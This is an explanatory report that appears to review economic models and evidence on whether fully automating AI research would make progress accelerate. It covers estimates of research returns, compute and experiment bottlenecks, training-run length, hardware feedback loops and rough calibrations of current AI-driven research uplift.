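In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho fitted the growth model more carefully to several kinds of software. The table gives their central estimates as Forethought reports them.

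| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |

Forethought considers the estimate for image recognition the most relevant to frontier AI, and its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. Ho and Whitfill's later central estimates for three subfields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Their 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last is entirely above 1.

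A rough check for language models gives an equally wide range. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff at leading laboratories tripled each year. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled each year, r would be about 1.0. If efficiency grew 10x a year, as in Ho's best guess for all training, r would be 2.1, and at Gundlach's 1.6x it would be 0.4. These figures cover different periods and companies, so none of the results is a proper estimate, but disagreement about efficiency alone is enough to move r from one side of 1 to the other.

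### What could bias the estimates

Research effort is hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill used the number of people who had published papers in a field, which leaves out anyone who contributed from a neighbouring field. This matters only if the two groups grow at different rates. Suppose efficiency doubles every 9 months and the number of authors doubles every 12, which gives an r of 1.33. If total effort, including the neighbouring fields, actually doubled every 8 months, r would be 0.89.

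A more serious problem is that computing power grew throughout the period the data cover. Some apparent software improvements, such as the Transformer's advantage at large scale, may have been possible only because researchers had more chips. Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower than the historical data suggest when compute is fixed or grows slowly.

Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as fine-tuning and better software tools around the model. Forethought cites an analysis that found single innovations of this kind often improved performance in a particular area as much as training with more than five times the compute. These gains multiply those from better initial training, so Forethought thinks including them could raise r by up to a factor of two.

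Davidson and Houlden try to correct for all of this by starting from the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and adjusting it in steps.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements after initial training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to exploit | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
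| Returns get worse as software nears its limits | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The 9/16 adjustment is the ratio of two estimates of how quickly efficiency doubled in image recognition. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 9 months. OpenAI held performance fixed, which excludes most of the gains that depend on larger hardware, and found 16 months. Most of the other adjustments are closer to guesses. The doubling in the top row restates the doubtful step E = kA, with θ set to 2. Davidson and Houlden chose 2 as a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. Without that doubling, r would already be down to about 0.85 before the last deduction.

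They settle on a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after full automation. Forethought's range is 0.5 to 2 once it allows for a fixed stock of chips. The two estimates are not independent, because Davidson worked on both and they draw on much of the same data. He and Eth also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. Caution is also warranted because, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, researchers have tested these growth models on industries that improve by a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be many times faster.

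On this evidence, r is somewhat more likely to be above 1 than below it. It can't stay above 1 forever, because software must eventually reach the limits of what a given set of chips can do.

### The initial jump and the limits of software

Davidson and Houlden built a simulation to estimate how far and how fast AI might progress. It begins when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This gives the company 900 times as much thinking, but progress speeds up by far less because the number of chips for experiments stays the same.

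Davidson and Houlden's growth model gives an immediate speed-up of about 15x. Thinking 30 times as fast contributes a factor of 30^0.5, or 5.5x, because half of software progress comes from compute. Having 30 copies contributes only 30^0.3, or 2.8x, because copies also duplicate each other's work. The surveys of AI researchers they cite imply 10x to 28x. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8x, with a range from 2x to 32x, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

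AI Futures Project's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses a thought experiment to argue for a large speedup from automating AI research. If a laboratory with far fewer and much slower-thinking researchers than today's would progress much more slowly, then one with many more and faster researchers should progress much more quickly. The essay acknowledges that the two changes may not be symmetric. A company could suffer badly from losing most of its staff and still have too few chips to make good use of 900 times as much thinking.

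The other important quantity is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first automated researcher takes 10^28 operations. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 in 30 years of learning, so AI training could become roughly 10,000 times more efficient before matching a person. They argue that human learning is itself far from ideal, partly because people spend little of their lives studying the subject they work on and can't copy what they know into another brain. Allowing roughly for these and other inefficiencies, they estimate that the total possible gain is between 10^6-fold and 10^16-fold. They describe much of this as guesswork, and the largest historical gain they cite is only a hundredfold, over three years.

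In the simulation, r falls by a constant amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. The table shows the probability of compressing different amounts of progress into a short period.

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden's estimates are in years of overall AI progress. They assume that software accounts for half of that progress, so making three years of overall progress in one year would take six years' worth of software progress. They advise against taking more than one significant figure seriously.

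With every parameter at its median, the initial jump accounts for nearly all of the speed-up. The value of r starts at 1.2 and falls below 1 after eight doublings, by which time the pace has risen only from 8x to about 9.3x. Progress then slows, but software still doubles about 26 times in the first year, compared with 4 times per year before the jump. That is equivalent to a little over three years of overall progress.

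The initial speed-up alone also nearly reproduces the headline probabilities. If the pace stayed at its new level for a year, a 6x jump would be enough for three years of progress and a 20x jump for ten. Davidson and Houlden's assumptions give jumps that large probabilities of 60% and 17%, compared with 57% and 18% from the full simulation. The figures are close because acceleration lifts some runs over the threshold while diminishing returns hold others below it, and the two effects roughly cancel. Someone who doubts the 57% would therefore do better to examine the initial speed-up before r.

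Other forecasters expect much more or much less. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt's median estimate is about a millionfold gain in effective compute in the first year. That equals six years of progress at the recent growth rate Davidson and Houlden use, 10x a year. They cite Greenblatt's estimate that such a gain might provide 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. They also report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt a software intelligence explosion would last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

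### A large speed-up with r below 1

Automation could speed up progress a great deal even if r is below 1, because so much of the effect comes from the initial jump. Forethought credits Greenblatt with this point in an article on a calculator for the speed-up.

If r is 0.7, everything else is set to Davidson and Houlden's median values, and the limit on software is left out, software doubles every three months before automation. After automation, the first doubling takes 11 days, and each one takes about 9% longer than the last. Software doubles about 15 times in the first year instead of 4, which is nearly four years of progress at the old pace. By the end of that year, progress has slowed from 8 times the old pace to twice the old pace, and software doubles only about 6 times in the second year. If r also falls as software nears its limit, software doubles about 13 times in the first year.

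In an example from Forethought's report with the same r, progress slows faster because the example doesn't account for duplicated work. Accounting for it would weaken the effect of any increase or decrease in the workforce. The first doubling takes a month, and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in ten months. Forethought considers this very roughly comparable to the yearly improvement in today's best systems from software, hardware and spending combined. Even as it slows, progress roughly matches the current overall pace for most of a year without new chips, though the example starts with systems that can already do all AI research.

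If the supply of chips keeps growing, part of the speed-up lasts. AI researchers run on chips, so their number rises with the supply of chips as well as with software quality. Measure all growth in doublings per year. When people do the research, steady software growth is r times the growth of staff. When AI does it, software growth g is r times the sum of chip growth and g itself, which gives

g = r × chip growth / (1 − r)

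If the supply of chips grows as fast as staff did before automation, software progress is 1/(1 − r) times as fast as it was then. That is 3.3 times as fast for an r of 0.7 and twice as fast for an r of 0.5, for as long as the chip supply keeps growing. These gains would bring forward the dates in many forecasts, even without runaway growth.

### How long each round takes

The growth equation treats research as a continuous process in which every small improvement immediately helps to find the next. In practice, many improvements start to help only when a developer has finished training a new model. Ord calls the time needed to go once around the loop the generation time, and shows that it changes the result. (He uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases as λ/β but usually has a different value.)

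Suppose that, in Chan and colleagues' example, a new model replaces the old one every three months and the workforce stays the same in between. In the continuous version, progress is ten times faster after 17 months, and software is about 370 times as good as at the start. With three-month rounds, software takes about 27 months to become that good. At month 18, shortly before the continuous equation reaches infinity, it is only about 18 times as good as at the start. Progress still accelerates, from a 1.4-fold improvement in the first round to a 3.5-fold improvement in the ninth, but it never becomes infinite.

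Ord proves in general that capability can't become infinite in finite time if every round takes at least some minimum time. Only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. Capability can become infinite in finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, described such a case in 1985. If each doubling of computing speed made digital researchers twice as fast, each doubling would take half as long as the one before. If the first took two years, speed would become infinite after four.

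Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. They range from decades for a new chipmaking technology to months for better initial training and seconds for changes to the software around a model. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out unless the model itself improves.

Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their simulation in which developers use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training, so that training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. Their probabilities changed by no more than two percentage points. But this version sets no minimum training time, and Ord thinks there is probably one.

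If there is such a minimum, he finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would pass through several phases. Growth starts at the rate human researchers can sustain and speeds up as automation shortens the rounds. Once the rounds can't get shorter, each one improves the system by about the same percentage, so growth is exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, growth levels off as the systems approach some limit.

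This makes early signs of acceleration hard to interpret. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, the standard equation would suggest that capability would become infinite within a fixed time. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would never become infinite. Ord therefore suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report how long their rounds take, especially for initial training and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

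## Computing power and waiting time as limits on automated research

Suppose a company replaces 1,000 human researchers with a million AI ones and buys no new chips. The AI researchers can plan far more experiments than people did, but the company can't run any more than before. If progress comes mainly from experiments, most of the AI researchers have nothing useful to do. This is the main objection to a software intelligence explosion. Estimates of r don't settle it, because they come from decades in which researchers and chips both multiplied.

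### How far thinking can replace chips

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can stand in for another. A standard formula for two equally weighted inputs is

output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/ε

where K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and ε is the elasticity. Let both inputs start at 1, then multiply labour by 1,000 and leave compute alone. If ε is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5 + 0.0005), or about 2. If ε is 2, ρ is 0.5 and output is (0.5 + 0.5 × 31.6)², or about 266.

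| Elasticity | Output with 10x labour | With 1,000x | With 1,000,000x | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |
| 0.9 | 2.9x | 17x | 88x | 512x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x | 1,000x | None |
| 2 | 4.3x | 266x | 250,000x | None |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, adding labour alone can raise output only up to a ceiling, but that ceiling may be high. At an elasticity of 0.9, a thousandfold increase in labour still raises output 17-fold. The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. At an elasticity of 0.5, it is 2x if compute has half the weight and 10x if it has a tenth. A shortage of chips is therefore a better argument against endless acceleration than against a large initial jump.

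Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this formula into a growth model in which AI does all the research using a fixed stock of chips. If the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, as in the models without a compute limit. If the elasticity is exactly 1, progress accelerates only if r multiplied by labour's weight is above 1. With equal weights, an r of 1.39 becomes 0.70, so progress slows. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires new ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because even a fixed human staff would then produce an explosion.

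Researchers with more time to think can design experiments more carefully, drop unpromising ones and learn more from small tests. But they still have to test whether an idea works in a large model, and so far more thinking has not removed the need for that test.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 when one input got cheaper relative to the other. For example, if wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using six times as much compute per employee, the elasticity is about 2.6. Each of the 27 observations covered one company's headcount, wages, chip rental price and training compute in one year. Their first estimate was 2.58, which would mean that compute and labour are easy to substitute for each other.

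The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as a frontier training run, or some fixed fraction of one, so experiments need more compute as frontier models grow. The estimated elasticity was then −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

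A made-up example shows how the same facts can support both answers. Suppose wages double, the price of a unit of compute falls to a tenth, and frontier training runs and research compute per employee both grow a thousandfold. Labour now costs 20 times as much relative to compute, and companies use 1,000 times as much compute per employee, so the elasticity is 2.3. But if compute is counted in frontier-sized experiments, each experiment costs 100 times as much as before, or 50 times as much relative to wages. Each employee still gets the same number of experiments despite the higher price, so the elasticity is zero.

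It is hard to choose between the two versions. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the first estimate, but it changed it enormously, which counts against the first version. The second has a worse problem with its data. Whitfill and Wu could not observe research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of frontier-sized experiments, one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. They warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

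The first estimate also depends on how compute is priced. It stays between about 1.5 and 2.8 in most of the robustness checks, but a different pricing method lowers it to 0.89, which is below the critical threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest better tests. A laboratory could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, and could save money by using AI agents as the labour. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

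### What developers spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. According to Denain and Wu, only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the rest of the year. Stock market filings from two Chinese companies show a similar pattern, with final runs taking 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

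These figures also cast doubt on Whitfill and Wu's assumption of one dollar of research compute for every three of training compute. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI spent nine dollars on other research computing for every dollar on final runs. Both relied on press reports that separate "research" from "training" without explaining the difference, and the training category evidently includes a lot of experimentation. An error in the assumed ratio would affect the estimated elasticity only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

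Heavy spending on experiments is not by itself evidence that compute is a bottleneck. A company would buy many chips if thinking couldn't replace experiments, but also if chips had become so cheap that running an experiment was more economical than working out the result by reasoning.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Research also needs large training runs if new methods work better at larger scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing modern improvements from small language models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed. Most single improvements saved less than half the compute. The improvements also overlapped, so together they gave a 7.9-fold gain over the older LSTM design, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

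Of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues counted, only two gave gains that grew with scale: replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, and striking a better balance between model size and training data. Extrapolated to about 10^22 operations, typical of notable models in 2023, the first gave a gain of 352x and the second 3.7x. The other changes together gave 2.6x, for a total of about 3,360x since 2012. At 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues think the total might be only about 20x, less than the 32x that chips would gain from ten years of Moore's law.

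To show how much measured progress depends on the comparison, Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of models that all use the same modern design, each with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice the baseline when measured against an ordinary Transformer. If compute stopped increasing, the 63% annual growth would stop, and any further gain would have to come from new methods.

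*Algorithmic progress in language models*, the source of the standard estimate of 3x a year, found that the tendency of newer methods to help more at larger scale was close to zero. A version of its model with only this kind of progress predicted results about as well as one with no progress. But newer models are usually bigger as well as better designed, so the two causes are hard to separate in historical data. Controlled experiments are better evidence that the effect exists.

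These experiments are weaker evidence of the effect's size. The largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had only 29 million parameters, and a small error in their estimate of how the LSTM scales would change the 2023 figures a lot. They also tested no methods introduced after 2023. Cunningham and colleagues call the result conclusive, but the experiments don't support a claim that strong.

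Even so, the effect could reverse a forecast. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as progress of 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier. On a logarithmic scale, the first is 44% of the second. Davidson and Houlden made a similar correction when they multiplied an r of 3 by 9/16, or 56%. They then subtracted 0.5 for worsening returns, which left 1.2. With 44% in place of 56%, the same steps give 3 × 0.44 − 0.5, or about 0.8, which is low enough to turn acceleration into slowing. Progress at small scale is only a rough guide, however, to what researchers could achieve on a large but fixed stock of chips.

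Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a formula. The usual assumption is that capability depends on algorithmic efficiency times training compute, A × T. They consider an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T (compute) is 100 and A (algorithms) is 50, capability is 5,000. Doubling A to 100 raises capability to 10,000, but raising A further, even to a million, adds nothing. With A at a million, doubling T to 200 would quadruple capability to 40,000. Automated researchers could therefore invent much better algorithms that nobody had enough chips to use.

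They also offer a reply. Developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected compute to keep growing, and so had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed amount. Academic laboratories, which can't afford large runs, already do some work of that kind. An AI system told to improve itself on fixed chips might look for different methods than a company that expects ten times the compute in two years. The argument is plausible because research follows incentives. It explains why such methods might exist undiscovered, but it doesn't show how many there are. A forecast that relies on it assumes that researchers can redirect their search and still progress at roughly the old rate.

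### Work that has to wait its turn

Some research takes time however many researchers and chips are available. The usual growth equation gives diminishing returns to parallel work but sets no limit on how much it can speed up progress. With a λ of 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 63 times as fast, and a million times as many make it about 4,000 times as fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that there must be a limit at any given moment. A factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes even if every engineer in the world worked on it, because they would have to find an improvement, build it and test it, usually several times over.

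He proposes that research depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or what he calls parallelization technology, the tools for dividing work among them and combining the results. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is an example. If a company has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 10,000, the other 990,000 add nothing until its tools improve.

The outcome depends on how quickly those tools improve. If they keep pace with the number of researchers, the standard forecast holds. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, an explosion comes later. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate. On this account, an r above 1 is necessary for an explosion but not sufficient.

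Trammell expects automation to speed up research a great deal anyway. Automated researchers can share memories, code and experiment logs without years of training, so the number that can usefully work together could make a large one-time jump. Each one may also become more intelligent, so progress need not depend on adding more of them. Copies of one model now tend to have the same ideas, but he thinks developers should eventually be able to make teams of AI systems more varied than teams of people.

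Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small open language model. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related test that METR ran on that problem. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agent found its first improvements much more cheaply but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. METR varied spending, not the number of agents, and the result comes from a single run, so it doesn't measure Trammell's limit. It does suggest more spending on today's agents soon stops helping, even on a task with a clear score.

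Training runs are the most familiar delay. Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models had grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. It estimates that GPT-4.5 trained for 90 to 165 days. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but when each experiment depends on the result of the last, five one-month runs still take five months.

There is an economic limit to the length of a run, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. If those improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that must finish on a given date achieves something proportional to

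L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Suppose efficiency grows 3x a year and chips offer 1.35x as much computing for the same money. Then g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's median estimate, and it expected frontier runs to reach that length around 2027.

The same calculation suggests that long runs would slow a software explosion less than they appear to. If software progress became ten times as fast, the best length would fall to about a month, because a longer run would be out of date before it finished. But a month-long run uses only about an eighth as much compute as a run of the original best length on the same chips, so the developer would lose some of the gain from better methods. The loss would be greater if those methods work well only at large scale.

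### Ways to get more from the same chips

The most promising workaround is to learn from small experiments. If a company can predict how a method will perform at full size from a test a thousand times smaller, it can run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change whether an intelligence explosion happens. But AI researchers might keep getting better at such predictions, and the number of useful experiments would then keep growing even if the number of chips didn't.

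Small experiments have misled AI researchers before. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used them to estimate how developers should divide extra compute between larger models and more data, and recommended too little data. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models. They estimate by extrapolation that following the old advice would have wasted nearly three quarters of the compute in a typical notable training run of 2023.

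Small tests may also lead researchers to reject good ideas. The 63% yearly gain described earlier, with compute growing about 4.1x a year, implies that a method's advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in scale. If a new method were half as efficient as the old one in a test at a hundredth of full size, it would be about twice as efficient at full size. Testing each method at several sizes would reveal the trend, but that takes more compute.

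Developers can also improve a model after its initial training, without repeating the longest training run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching from ordinary language models to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to using as much as 10 times the initial training compute. But reasoning models need more computing power to run, so a fixed stock of chips can run fewer of them to do research.

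Finally, researchers could waste less computing power. Denain and Wu note that experiments usually keep chips less busy than final training runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. AI agents are already good at some of the work needed to reduce this waste. If they raised the share of chip capacity used in experiments from 15% to 30%, the same chips could run twice as many experiments. Such a gain can happen only a few times before the chips are fully busy.

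All of this would probably raise the limit on automated research considerably. Only better prediction from small tests could keep raising it indefinitely, and there is no good measurement of how quickly AI systems are improving at such prediction. Published probabilities of an intelligence explosion often leave out this limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports self-sustaining acceleration on fixed compute in 49% of simulations, but its model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. The figure is therefore too high if compute for either training or experiments is seriously short.

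### Whether AI can enlarge the supply of chips

The number of chips is expected to grow. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3x a year. At that rate, the stock would grow more than fivefold over the 17 months it takes for progress to become ten times as fast in Chan and colleagues' example. Forecasters who hold the number of chips fixed are testing whether software alone could be enough for rapid progress.

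The present growth is hard to sustain, though. Epoch AI argues that the world would have to build computing capacity even faster for frontier models to keep scaling, when capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. It thinks building faster would require dramatic economic changes.

AI might help bring those changes about. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI can write better software, design better chips, and, with robots, build more chip factories. The table gives their very rough probabilities that progress would accelerate after full automation, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

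| Loop | Estimated r | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance with the loops above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1 | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | About 4 | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Clearly above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The figure for chip technology starts from a historical r of about 5 for all spending on hardware research. Multiplying this by 60%, for the share that comes from human thinking, and then doubling it because more computing power also allows smarter models gives 6. This is lowered to 4 because the easiest improvements have already been made. The 65% chance seems low for an r of 4. It reflects deference to experts who believe current chip technology is near its physical limits.

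In this framework, the values of r for different loops add up. If software alone has an r of 0.7 and better chip design adds 0.5, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates, even though neither loop would accelerate it alone. But r measures whether each doubling comes sooner than the last, not how long the first one takes, and new chips take time to make. The hardware loops are therefore a better answer to the claim that a compute shortage would stop acceleration than to the claim that it would delay it.

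Revenue from better AI also pays for more chips and data. With this economic loop included, Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for acceleration that simplifies to

core loop + y × (gain from more training compute and data + gain from more research compute) > 1

where y is the percentage by which output, and so the money for compute and data, rises when AI capability rises by 1%. Suppose the core loop has a strength of 0.6, so that software progress would fizzle out by itself, and the two gains are 1 and 0.6. Progress then accelerates if y is above 0.25.

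The value of y depends on whose output it is. A single AI company's revenue has typically grown about 3x a year, although investors still provide most of the money the company spends. The effect on the whole economy has been much smaller so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% over the next three.

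Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine the feedback loops in one model. Improvements in each field of research make research in other fields more productive, and higher output funds more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In their simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years, a result called a singularity, when AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

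The simulation assumes full automation of software research, and this assumption matters most to that result. Someone who expects full automation in 2035 would count the six years from then. Since people still do 95% of the work outside software research, the outcome also depends heavily on how much improved software helps other kinds of research and how much of the extra output is reinvested in research and chips.

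The model bases its pace of AI progress on past trends. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the model, cites the standard estimate of 3x a year for algorithmic efficiency, along with sixty years of Moore's law. If part of that efficiency gain came from using larger computers, as Gundlach and colleagues believe, the trend overstates what better methods can do alone. This is less of a problem for the model than for a software-only forecast, because its supply of chips also grows.

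Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. That condition is hard to meet because some of the tasks are physical or political. In the United States, developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because local residents opposed them, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

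## How strong the feedback is now

Models of full automation describe a situation that doesn't exist yet. People still direct most AI research, so better AI speeds up only part of the work. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation from published figures to estimate whether this partial feedback can already keep progress accelerating.

### The calibration

They write the strength of the feedback loop as a product of three elasticities:

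loop strength = return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1 and fizzles if it is below 1.

The return to research is the same r as in models of full automation. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1, because they estimate that efficiency and research inputs both tripled each year. The third factor comes from the ECI scores of models trained with different amounts of compute. Across those models, 1% more compute goes with a gain of about 0.065 points. The paper assumes that 1% more efficiency has the same effect, since either one raises effective compute by 1%. (The paper gives the elasticity as 6.5, because it measures capability as e to the power of the ECI.)

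There is almost no evidence about the middle factor, how much research effort grows when models improve, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be to keep the loop going. With a return of 1, a 1% gain in efficiency has to produce at least 1% more research effort. That gain raises a model's score by 0.065 points, so a one-point increase has to raise research effort by at least 1% / 0.065, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

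The estimate of the actual figure starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not shown conclusively that AI sped up engineering at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a 4x uplift, which works out to a compounded gain of 9% per point. Sustaining acceleration would take 15% per point, so the feedback loop is too weak.

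The feedback's strength is about 0.56, which is still large enough to matter. Suppose a company hires enough people to raise its research effort by 1%, and this eventually makes its algorithms 1% more efficient than they would otherwise have been. The better models then add another 0.56%, which leads to another 0.32%, and so on, until the total gain is about 2.3%.

### How easily the verdict changes

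In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The table shows the results of putting other values into the same formula. These variations are not in the paper.

| Assumption changed | Gain needed per ECI point | Actual gain per point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows 10x a year, not 3x | 7% | 9% | 1.2 |
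| True uplift is 2x, not 4x | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Research inputs grow 10x a year, not 3x | 32% | 9% | 0.27 |
| Efficiency grows 10x and uplift is 2x | 7% | 4% | 0.59 |

If the uplift is 4x, the conclusion reverses if efficiency grows faster than about 7x a year, which is well within the range of current estimates. If the uplift is 2x, the threshold is about 49x a year.

However, a forecaster's assumption about efficiency growth has to fit the growth of the index. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has risen roughly 15 points a year since 2024. With the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, effective compute grew about 10x a year. If training compute grew 5x a year, efficiency only doubled each year, and the required gain is 24% per point. If training compute hardly grew, efficiency grew 10x a year, and the required gain is 7% per point. The conclusion therefore depends heavily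 on how much compute developers have used for their recent models, and public data on that has been scarce since 2024.

The growth rate of research inputs is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues assume that this use is still a small part of research spending. If it averaged 15% of spending while growing that fast, total research inputs would be growing about 10x a year.

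The 32% threshold would be unreliable in that case, because this way of estimating r assumes steady growth. After a sudden surge in effort, better algorithms take time to appear, so the return looks lower than it is.

### Whether 4x is the right uplift

Cunningham and colleagues think 4x is very likely an overestimate. The figure is self-reported, and it describes how much more people get done, but their work is only one input to research. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. If labour has a weight of one third, making people 4 times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold. That is 3% per point, which lowers the loop strength to 0.19.

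The two figures in the calculation also come from different models. Staff described their work with Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the gap between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview were 20 points above 3.7 Sonnet, for example, a 4x uplift would amount to 7% per point.

The paper also suggests estimating the response from what companies spend. If a company divides its research budget efficiently and spends a tenth of it on running AI models, 1% more AI labour should raise its total research effort by about 0.1%. A 2023 study of how compute for training and for running models can replace each other implies that one more ECI point is worth about 15% to 30% more AI labour, so it would raise this company's research effort by 1.5% to 3%. To reach the 15% threshold, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running models. No laboratory publishes the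 share it spends this way, and the 15% to 30% range may not hold for today's agents.

All these figures are averages, and the response is probably rising. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the first 8 of the 16 points brought the uplift to 1.3x and the next 8 brought it to 4x, the response rose from about 3% per point to 14%, just below the threshold.

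Amdahl's law gives a reason to expect this pattern. If AI does 10% of the work in almost no time, people get about 1.1 times as much done. If it does 80%, they get 5 times as much done, and if it does 90%, 10 times as much. The same increase in automation has a much larger effect when little human work remains, until something other than labour, such as chips for experiments, limits the pace of research.

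### Whether models are improving faster

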